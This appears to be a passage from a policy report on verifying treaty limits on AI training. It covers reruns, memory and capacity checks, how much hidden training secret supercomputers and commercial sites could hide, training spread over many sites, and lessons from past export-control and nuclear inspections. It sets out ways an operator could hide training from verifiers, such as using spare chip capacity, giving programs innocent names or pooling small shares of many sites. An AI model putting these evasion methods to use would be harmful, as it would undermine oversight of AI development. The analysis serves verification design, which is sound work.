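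Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory, so the 70-billion-weight model leaves 20 gigabytes for caches. If the caches were empty, that would be enough to train a model of about 1.25 billion weights, at 16 bytes per weight. But 5,000 such pairs would have 100 terabytes of cache space, and a training run spread over all of them could be large. The verifier would have to check the caches as well, or limit the traffic between pairs. The working draft treats memory checks as an optional addition to network recording because the equipment has to be much closer to the chips, which makes it more complex and expensive to install.

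Capacity accounting applies the same idea to time. Reruns measure how long the declared work takes on a given chip, and the verifier compares the total with the hours available. The verifier can then ask the operator to switch off chips with no declared work, or test whether they are idle. Confirmed records would also support the power-based bound on hidden compute, which assumes that the declared work is reported correctly.

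Hours alone are a poor measure, however, because a busy chip may have a lot of unused arithmetic capacity. When an H100 decodes for 64 conversations at once, memory limits its speed, and the arithmetic units are active only about a fifth of the time, even ignoring the caches. A grid simulation can leave even more of that capacity unused. Training on the same chip would compete for memory bandwidth and slow the declared job, so the verifier could look for jobs that took longer than their reruns. But jobs without hidden training also run slowly at times, and nobody has measured how much training would fit within the normal variation.

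If a simulation is secret, the verifier cannot calculate what the memory should contain or how long the job should take. The verifier could still fill the memory that the operator declares free. If the operator says the simulation uses 60 of a chip's 80 gigabytes, the verifier can account for the other 20 but has to take the operator's word for the 60.

### Programs the verifier may not read

Re-execution has a more basic weakness when the code is secret. A matching rerun shows that the program turns the recorded input into the recorded output, but it doesn't show the verifier what kind of calculation the program performs. If an operator declared a program that trains a neural network as a physics code, it would pass this test just as well as a real physics code.

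Someone or something therefore has to examine the program. In the working draft, software approved by both sides would do this inside the guarded computers and release only a verdict. The draft designs this screening for AI work, where the software would check whether a job was training or inference and whether the model was on an approved list. To screen a simulation, the software would have to detect a training loop anywhere in a large scientific program. Some programs legitimately contain one, so it would also have to determine the size and purpose of the training.

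The operator would in turn have to let computers it did not build read its code. Under the draft's proposal, the operator could watch and delay every outgoing signal and strip out hidden messages, and the verdict would be withheld if the two sides' computers disagreed. The verifier's computer could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the draft proposes an agreed limit on faults, beyond which the operator could treat them as spying.

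## How much cover scientific and military supercomputers give

A government may have honest reasons for refusing to let inspectors read a secret simulation program, and it would give the same reasons if the program trained a language model. The amount of training it could hide this way depends on the size of its supercomputers. There are only a few very large scientific and military supercomputers, and enough is public about most of them to make a rough estimate of that amount.

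### A hundred days at full speed

Suppose a machine has 10,000 accelerators, and each sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second during training, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the machine does

10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Real supercomputers need a correction, because some of their chips are much slower than an H100 and others are more than twice as fast.

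El Capitan in California is the largest American machine for simulating nuclear weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs it, lists 46,080 AMD MI300A chips and a peak speed of 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> 16-bit operations a second, or about 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> per chip. AMD rates each chip at about 9.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> for multiplying 16-bit matrices. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), from TOP500, the organisation that ranks supercomputers, reports that El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10<sup>19</sup> on a mixed-precision benchmark. That would be an implausibly high 92% of the laboratory's peak, so AMD's rating is probably closer to the truth for AI work. The table gives a range from 40% of the laboratory's figure to 40% of AMD's.

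The table uses speeds that researchers measured while training neural networks on Frontier, Aurora and the Sunway machine. LineShine's figure is its benchmark result, so training would be slower. The other machines are assumed to reach 40% of their 16-bit peak. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the power draw of the five largest machines.

| Machine | Declared use | Accelerators | Power (megawatts) | Training speed (10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) | Operations in 100 days |
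|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | Nuclear weapons simulation | 46,080 | 29.7 | 7.3–18 | 0.6–1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Aurora, US | Open science | about 64,000 | 38.7 | 10 | 8.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| JUPITER, Germany | Open science | about 24,000 | 15.8 | 9.6 | 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| LineShine, China | National computing centre | none (45,360 processors) | 42.2 | under 7.9 | under 6.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
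| Frontier, US | Open science | about 38,000 | 24.6 | 3.2–4.6 | 2.8–4.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Lux, US | AI for science, paid private use | about 4,030 | 5.6 for the chips alone | 4.0 | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Tuolumne, US | Open science | 4,608 | 3.6 | 0.7–1.8 | 0.6–1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Venado, US | Research at the weapons laboratories | about 2,560 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| New Sunway, China | Scientific computing | none (96,000 processors) | about 35, unofficially | 1.0 | 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

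*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training GPT-4, 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for Llama 3.1 and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5. The two GPT figures are outside estimates. El Capitan would need 42 to 105 days, running nothing else, to perform the number of operations estimated for GPT-5.

The newest models have probably used more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would occupy all of El Capitan for ten months to a little over two years.

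El Capitan also has simulations to run, so a hidden training run would more likely get a share of the machine. Using a tenth of it for a year is equivalent to using the whole machine for 36.5 days, or 2.3 to 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than GPT-4's training but less than GPT-5's. The job queue would allow this. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan*, an ordinary job can use up to 4,150 of the machine's 11,520 nodes for 24 hours. A tenth of the machine is well below the node limit, and a training run could work within the time limit by saving its state and restarting, as long runs routinely do. The laboratory can also waive its own rules.

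The Chinese entries are less certain. China stopped submitting its fastest machines to TOP500 around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*, and did not resume until it submitted LineShine in June 2026. The November list from TOP500 (2026) has no other new large Chinese system. LineShine uses ordinary processors without AI accelerators, and Tom's Hardware does not consider it a world-leading machine for AI training.

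### Models that scientific machines have trained

Researchers have already trained neural networks on several of these machines, mostly to test speed. In 2023, a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a language model with 175 billion weights on 1,024 of Frontier's accelerators and one with a trillion weights on 3,072. The chips reached 36% and 32% of their peak speed, respectively. In a 2024 test on 16,384 accelerators, another team reached about 22% of peak speed. These tests did not produce finished models.

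Argonne National Laboratory has trained language models on Aurora in a project called AuroraGPT, but the fastest training reported there was for weather forecasting. In 2025, researchers trained a weather network with up to 80 billion weights on about 60,000 of Aurora's accelerators, at 1.02 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. This run, too, was a speed test. A weather project that sustained this speed would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than four months. GraphCast, whose training took only about 900 accelerator-days, is therefore a poor guide to how large legitimate weather training could become.

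Alps, a Swiss scientific supercomputer with Nvidia chips, was used to train Apertus, a language model released in 2025. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly twice the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

Researchers in China reported in 2022 that they had used all of a new Sunway supercomputer to train a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion weights. The machine sustained just over 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. In 100 days at that speed, it would do about two fifths of the computing used to train GPT-4.

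Scientific supercomputers can train large AI models, though often less efficiently than commercial machines. An inspector therefore could not rule out AI training on a machine just because its owner built it for physics.

### Government machines with declared AI work

Some government machines are officially intended partly for AI, so their operators could not honestly declare them as simulation machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) gives AI training as one reason for building such a fast computer. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) also describes AI as part of the machine's future work.

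In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on a classified network for researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. So even a classified site may have to declare AI inference as well as simulation.

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is one of the newest American government AI supercomputers. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives its peak speed as 20 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for training with 8-bit numbers, about 63 times its speed for simulation with 64-bit numbers. Scientists can run a simulation on Frontier, store the results on a file system that both machines share, and train a network on them with Lux. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), the first projects include producing AI models for materials science and forecasting river flow.

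Half of Lux's time is for sale to outside partners, whose work can be proprietary. The smallest contract would cover 3,200 accelerators for 18 days. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip (40% of the 16-bit peak), that is about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Commercial confidentiality could be a reason to refuse inspection, even though the site is not a weapons laboratory.

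Much larger government machines are planned. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and delivery expected in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer* reports Nvidia's figure of 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for the pair, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second per GPU. That figure appears to be for 4-bit numbers under ideal conditions, and the 16-bit speed is about an eighth of it. At 40% of the 16-bit speed, Solstice would do about 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, more than all nine machines in the table together.

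The Solstice supercomputer's declared purposes include training frontier models for open science. An agreement that banned such training would have to change those purposes, and inspectors would then have to check that a site designed for training was running only inference or simulation.

Los Alamos expects two more machines, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reports that their platform will run traditional simulations and AI agents on the same hardware. Weapons laboratories will have more capacity for both kinds of work, but Bennet gives no chip counts from which to estimate the increase.

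### One per cent of the commercial sites

At the top of their ranges, the nine machines in the table would together do about 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. About 145,000 H100s could do the same.

Commercial AI sites have far more computing power than the nine supercomputers. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch's count of 96 large sites, with computing power equal to 15.8 million H100s. The two largest account for 2.1 million, almost 15 times as much as the nine supercomputers combined. An operator that used 1% of the capacity at the 96 sites for hidden training would have more computing power for it than all nine supercomputers could provide together.

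Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of this commercial capacity serves users. But even if inference used only a tenth of it, that would be about 11 times the capacity of the nine supercomputers. Commercial inference therefore gives more cover than the supercomputers do. The gap may be even wider, because the supercomputer total counts all nine machines in full, as if scientists gave them up completely.

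Per chip, however, a weapons laboratory provides better cover than a chatbot company. The company's secrets are mainly commercial, and it can let guarded computers rerun some of its replies as a check. A verifier at El Capitan, a supercomputer used for nuclear weapons work, might get no sample to rerun.

### Lawful reasons to refuse

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* places El Capitan in the Secure Computing Facility, the laboratory's classified computing area. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, even before anyone has reviewed it. A weapons code contains knowledge gained from past nuclear tests, and its inputs may describe the shape and materials of an actual warhead.

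The timing of jobs could be sensitive too. If a laboratory suddenly ran many long simulations of one warhead, a rival might infer that the warhead had a fault. A detailed power record could show such a burst without revealing any code, so the operator could plausibly object to a power meter as well.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its five recognised nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, so a government willing to show its codes to a nuclear rival still could not show them to inspectors from most other countries. Inspectors checking nuclear warheads have faced similar restrictions.

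If the operator relied on all these objections, the verifier would lose the witnessed recordings and the reruns, and could not read any of the code. It might still be able to count the chips and read the site's average power over a week or a month, but a cautious verifier would then have to assume that the whole machine might be used for training.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes that where verification cannot provide assurance, inspectors have the hardware powered off and check that it stays off. This would work technically, but the paper does not analyze questions of sovereignty. The United States uses simulation to maintain its nuclear weapons without underground tests, an official at the nuclear weapons agency told Nextgov. A demand to switch off El Capitan would threaten its ability to do so, and a nuclear power would probably reject the agreement rather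 than comply.

Inspectors could learn more about a machine before it becomes classified. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory planned to run at least three unclassified programs on El Capitan as part of certifying it for classified work. Venado spent about a year on open research before moving to classified work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). During such a period, inspectors could count the chips, install sensors and record the power signatures of unclassified programs.

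They could also return later to Tuolumne, El Capitan's open-science counterpart, which uses the same kind of chip. But the real weapons codes might have different signatures from the public ones, and any alarms they caused would restart the same dispute over access.

This secrecy covers a limited amount of computing. El Capitan and Venado together equal at most about 48,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the capacity at Epoch's 96 commercial sites. Whether inspectors could tolerate leaving such machines unchecked depends on the training threshold they enforce. Rahman describes a proposed ban on pre-training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. El Capitan could exceed that limit in 15 to 38 hours, but would need at least two months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Exempting classified machines would therefore make a very low threshold almost impossible to enforce, but would be less serious if the ban started at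 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more.

The estimate also assumes that governments do not classify more machines. Venado's move shows that a government can classify an existing AI supercomputer. If it classified one the size of Solstice, the hidden capacity would be several times what El Capitan and Venado provide today.

### A small share of each site

An operator could also pool computing capacity from several declared sites, taking no more from each than the amount inspectors could not account for. The sites would have to train one model together over much slower links than those inside a supercomputer.

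Rahman studied how well this could work. In the method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, *H*, before the sites average the changes they have made. They compress the changes first, so they have much less to send. The study estimates the share of computing that remains useful, compared with training at one site, as

η = η<sub>H</sub> × η<sub>comp</sub> × η<sub>rep</sub>.

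The first factor accounts for copies drifting apart while the sites work separately. For a model with 250 billion weights, Rahman uses η<sub>H</sub> = 1 − 0.05 × log<sub>10</sub>(*H*), where *H* is the number of steps between exchanges. This gives about 0.92 when the sites exchange changes every 50 steps. The second factor covers errors from compression and is about 0.99, even with 150-fold compression. The third accounts for the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually has the largest effect.

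In configurations that Rahman chose to minimise cost, the share of computing that remained useful fell from about 80% with two sites to 60% with seven, 37% with 34 and 26% with 101. The model size and other settings also changed between these cases, so the decline is not due to the number of sites alone.

Rahman considered small, unregistered sites, most with the computing power of 16 H100s or less, linked at only 100 million bits a second. Declared supercomputers would have several advantages over them, including enough memory for a large model and faster links. Rahman's small sites lose further efficiency because they must train smaller models for longer than is ideal. With links of a billion bits a second, 16 of them kept 82% of their computing useful.

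If the United States diverted a tenth of the capacity of its six machines in the table for 100 days, they would provide 2.3 to 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If 60% of that remained useful, as with Rahman's seven sites, the result would equal 1.4 to 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a single site. The upper figure matches the estimate for GPT-4. This extrapolation is rough because the six machines differ greatly in speed and use chips from three manufacturers. However, Rahman cites experiments that mixed different chips without making the model worse.

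The evidence for much larger runs is weak. Rahman's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies and models of up to 16 billion weights. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of GPT-5's estimated total. A run across six supercomputers would stay within the tested number of copies, but its model would have to be much larger than most of those tested.

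The sites would also need to exchange data. At 2 bytes per weight, the changes to a model with 250 billion weights take up 500 gigabytes, or about 3.3 gigabytes after 150-fold compression. Rahman expects monitoring the Internet for such traffic to favour the evader, because the volume is small and encryption hides the content. But at a declared site, inspectors might control every cable that leaves the building. A recorder like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose would then let them ask what the traffic contained.

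Secrecy could help the verifier here. A classified network is supposed to be separate from open ones, so a regular exchange between El Capitan and Frontier would need a connection that should not exist. Inspectors could check for one at the edge of the building without reading a weapons code. Encrypted links between two classified sites would be harder to check, because a government could again refuse to explain them.

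Spreading a run over commercial sites would provide much more computing. One percent of the capacity at the 96 sites equals about 158,000 H100s, or an average of 1,650 per site. Over 100 days, those chips would do about 5.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even at the 26% efficiency that Rahman found for 101 sites, this would equal about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at one site.

No company owns all 96 sites, so a run on that scale would require competitors to cooperate or a government to order it. But ITPro quotes an estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A verifier that judged each of their sites separately could find the amount of unexplained computing acceptable at every one and still miss a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To catch such a run, it would have to add up the unexplained computing at all the sites under one government's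 control.

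## What earlier inspection regimes achieved

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States sold fast computers abroad for weather forecasting and research, and worried that the buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons. As with hidden AI training on a declared machine, the United States knew where each computer was but could not be sure what it was calculating.

### Supercomputers sold for the weather

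Early supercomputer safeguards mostly controlled who could use the machines. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the record of a meeting of US officials, mentions an international regime that denied access to nationals of countries under the Western technology embargo. Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds.

By the 1990s, the list of possible conditions was longer, according to *Export Controls* (Johnson, 1997), testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The government could require the exporter or the buyer to limit access to the computer or inspect its logs and output. The buyer might also have to accept remote electronic monitoring, or visits from officials or company staff who would review the programs. In the strictest arrangements, the manufacturer's technicians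 ran the machine in a closed facility and the buyer received only the results.

India, which wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, objected to the demands for American operators and surprise inspections as infringements of its sovereignty. The two governments reached a tentative deal in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The details were secret, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, Washington had reportedly dropped both demands. When they signed the agreements in October 1987, India settled for a Cray with one processor instead of the two-processor model it had asked for, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported. Washington had partly replaced supervision with a weaker machine, but the computer remained under direct US security at the weather centre until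 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996).

These safeguards did stop some work. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites Indian press reports that aeronautical engineers tried to use the weather computer for urgent calculations on combat aircraft and missiles, and were turned away. Cray's officials presented this as proof that the safeguards worked, but the engineers had openly stated their purpose. The guards might not have recognised a missile calculation that a meteorologist submitted as a weather model.

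A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, collapsed in December 1992 after a two-year dispute over safeguards. India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. It could use the Param in its nuclear programme without restriction, and according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), it refused to let US officials test the machine's speed. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, told Auerbach that the policy was vindicated because India had been forced to build its own computer. That may be right, but the US government also lost its chance to see what the computer in Bangalore was used for.

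### An executable with an innocent name

The best description of a monitor's work comes from China, where IBM sold several supercomputers to the national weather service. The export licence for one required a US citizen to check its logs. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who was already tuning weather programs there, took on this role. He told The Next Platform that each log entry included details such as the program's name and how long the job ran. Every three months he sorted the jobs into groups and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the US government. He never saw anything suspicious.

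Christidis pointed out that nobody would call a file NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe, so he had to look at the pattern of use. He knew the weather programs well and presumably had a good idea of how long they should take. A weapons code with a weather program's name and a plausible running time could still have ended up in the weather group. His record contains no known cases of forbidden work, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The Chinese government would also have had little reason to run secret work on the one machine that an American was watching.

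Most buyers got much less attention. In 1998, US officials told congressional auditors that they no longer reviewed computer logs and did no remote monitoring, and that checking compliance was ultimately the exporter's job. Experts at the US weapons laboratories said it was easy to conceal how a computer was used. An inspector could find out more by examining the data inside the machine, but this was costly and intrusive, and the officials who made the visits were not trained to do it.

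Inspectors who visited exported computers could confirm that the machines were there. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1999 report, found that the Commerce Department had completed checks on 104 of the 390 high-performance computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that required a check. The department rated all 104 favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and that nothing was inconsistent with the licence. A further check, not yet complete, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. In May 2000, GAO told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that such visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but, as traditionally conducted, did not verify how the computers were used.

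Engineers had been working on better tools since at least 1994. One was an operating system that would run only approved programs, which they thought might suit weather centres. Another was a sealed recorder, like the black box in an aircraft, that would keep a permanent log. These were precursors of attestation and of the network recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Nobody had shown at the time that they were affordable and could withstand a determined operator, and three decades later nobody has fully shown this for their successors either.

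### Pollution models at Chelyabinsk

The Russian case shows the risk of relying on declared uses. In November 1995, the American company Convex applied for licences to export computers to Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, and IBM later applied too. The stated purposes were environmental modelling and nuclear safety, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Then Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to Washington that another, faster Convex machine would help confirm the reliability of the Russian arsenal. In October 1996, the US government returned the pending applications without action because it could not learn enough about how the laboratories would use the computers.

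By then, four American machines had already gone to Chelyabinsk-70. The Arms Control Association reports that Silicon Graphics sold them in September for $650,000 without a licence. Johnson cites press reports that the Russian ministry had told one seller that its computer would model water pollution from radioactive substances. The seller had little excuse for believing this. A year earlier, the Commerce Department's guide for exporters had listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

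Arzamas-16 obtained IBM computers through European middlemen. The ministry at first admitted to having one, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* later put the number at 16. GAO's *Export Controls*, a companion to its 1998 report, records that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

This became known because Mikhailov himself announced the purchases and said the machines would help maintain Russia's nuclear weapons, not because an inspector examined a computer. If he had kept quiet, a visitor to Chelyabinsk-70 might have found the four computers running a real pollution model, since the laboratory could have switched programs before the visit and switched back afterwards.

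According to a US official cited in the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, the policy was to refuse an export to a suspected proliferator if the United States could not safeguard it and no government programme covered it. On that basis, officials had voted against sending a Cray supercomputer to a classified Israeli site that Americans could not visit. Washington then raised the speed at which a computer needed a security plan. The Israeli machine was below the new threshold, so it could go to the site even though Americans still could not visit.

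This leverage is the main thing a treaty on AI training would lack. The United States could refuse to sell, but a verifier at a machine such as El Capitan has nothing to withhold except the agreement itself. The modern problem is easier in one respect, though. GAO reported that personal computers were adequate for designing a rudimentary nuclear weapon, so even a small amount of diverted computing could matter. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, so a verifier can overlook a great deal of smaller work.

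### Dummy servers

US controls on AI chips still mainly govern where the chips are and who has them. When the US government loosened its rules for a class of chips just below the most advanced, it required exporters to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). None of these conditions would reveal whether an authorised user was training a model.

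The government also makes few visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years, or about one for every 14,600 exports. That ratio covers all goods, and officials choose shipments that look risky, so they may check AI chips at a higher rate. But 23 of the 642 checks never took place, and the bureau's managers did not know this until the auditors told them.

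Visiting inspectors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men helped smuggle servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest that getting a cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip is a stronger test than reading its serial number.

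They rate on-site inspection as highly effective for establishing where chips are. They rate the available methods for establishing what the chips are used for as less effective, giving a "low" to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business and a "medium" to auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* considers it nearly impossible to verify the use of American chips once they are in China. That judgement concerns present export controls, which give inspectors few rights, and a treaty could grant them more.

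### Three inspections or seven

A central issue in the 1963 test-ban talks was that inspectors could measure seismic signals but could not always tell whether an underground nuclear explosion or an earthquake had caused them. In principle the signals differ, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others. When the event is small and the instruments are far away, background noise can hide the difference.

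The United States therefore wanted to inspect some of the unexplained events on site. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose seismometers leave 50 unexplained events in a year, five of which are secret tests, and a visit to the site of a test always finds evidence. If inspectors pick events at random, three visits have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. Seismology cannot determine which chance is high enough. War on the Rocks argues that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

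An AI agreement would need a similar judgement, but with very different numbers. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, even one false alarm per chip a year would use up seven inspections in about six hours. Inspectors would need an easier way to settle most alarms, such as asking for a sealed record and rerunning it, and could save visits for the rest.

Visits would also find less evidence of AI training than of a nuclear test. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive gases, which inspectors may still detect weeks later. An operator can delete a training program in seconds. It has to keep the weights if it wants to use the model, but a 140-gigabyte file fits on a hand-sized drive. An inspector who arrives the next day therefore depends almost entirely on evidence recorded at the time that the operator could not alter.

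### Missiles that share a first stage

Inspectors had more success with radiation measurements under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons along the outside of the missile canister, without opening it. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns were different.

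Help Net Security argues that AI has no comparable signal, because nothing on the outside of a model shows how it will behave in a war. The objection does not apply in the same way to training, because training is a physical activity and the laboratory tests found traces of it in the current that a chip draws. Like the neutron measurement, Kimpson's signature check compares an object with a recording of something permitted.

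The missile inspectors had an easier job. They had to distinguish two designs that both sides knew, and nobody could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 between readings, so one measurement was enough to identify a missile. A reading from an accelerator is out of date as soon as the operator loads another program, so the verifier has to keep measuring, and each measurement could produce a false alarm.

Monitors in Iraq in the 1990s had a task closer to telling hidden AI training apart from declared computing. Iraq could keep short-range missiles but not longer-range ones, and might test the engines of both on the same stand. Avellar and Grunewald note that a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at these test stands to confirm that no forbidden activity took place. Continuous monitoring can therefore work at a site with permitted uses. However, cameras would be less useful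 for computing, because a rack of accelerators looks the same whatever it is calculating, while rocket engines differ visibly in size.

### A template from a real warhead

When a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors have to confirm that the object in each container is a warhead and not a dummy, without seeing its design. One proposed solution is to compare each object with a template. Equipment measures the radiation from a reference warhead and stores the result where nobody can read it, then measures each further object and reports only whether it matches.

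If the reference item is a dummy, every similar dummy will match it and pass inspection. The usual solution is to let inspectors choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty. A state that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defence, so the chosen warhead is probably real. Inspectors then have to keep it under seal until they measure it.

Inspectors could do something roughly similar for computing by making their reference recordings on a chatbot service while it answers the public, or on a weather centre's machines during the morning forecast. An operator would struggle to fake either one, because millions of users would notice.

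But this would show only that the declared work was present. An operator could still contaminate the recordings, as in Kimpson's test, by training a model on the same chips while those chips run the public service. Inspectors would also have to return, because a company may replace its chatbot software within weeks, unlike a warhead's plutonium, which gives off much the same radiation for decades. And many weapons codes have no public service from which inspectors could take a reference.

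### An anomaly is a question

Nuclear safeguards have the most developed procedure for results that look wrong. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts of a plant that handles uranium or plutonium by calculating

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, even when the operator is honest, because every measurement has an error and material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors treat a large difference as an anomaly. They ask the operator to explain it, examine the records and measure again.

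In 1994, it became known that a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai had about 70 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors could not measure properly. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The plutonium was dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the fuel, and the company spent about two years cleaning it out. Around the same time, the agency found a much smaller discrepancy in North Korea, whose plutonium samples did not match its claim to have separated plutonium only once. North Korea refused the agency's request to inspect two more sites, and in 1993 the agency's board declared it in breach of its obligations. Inspectors could tell that the larger discrepancy, at Tokai, was innocent because Japan let them keep investigating.

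The International Atomic Energy Agency's board could report North Korea to the United Nations without proof that it was building a bomb. The standard safeguards agreement lets the board report a state if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. A treaty on AI training could adopt the same principle, so that an operator would have to help resolve an alarm or accept the consequences of leaving it open. US export inspectors already rate a check "unverified" when they cannot complete it, and that rating can put the buyer on a watch list.

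Compute accounting resembles nuclear material accounting, with chip-hours in place of plutonium. But nobody can go back and measure what an accelerator did last week, the way inspectors could still weigh the dust at Tokai. A gap in the record may therefore stay unexplained even when the operator is willing to help. An agreement would have to set a limit in advance on how many such gaps are acceptable, or honest operators would slowly come under suspicion.

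Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on routine checks at individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. The agency now assesses a state's activities as a whole. A verifier would need to do the same to notice a training run spread thinly over many declared sites.

### What the inspector learns along the way

All these regimes had to deal with the inspected side's fear of spying. War on the Rocks argues that AI will make this problem worse. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what crosses the network. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks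 are and which sites do military work.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to arms control because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and sits in a factory full of trade secrets. Data centres fall somewhere between the two.

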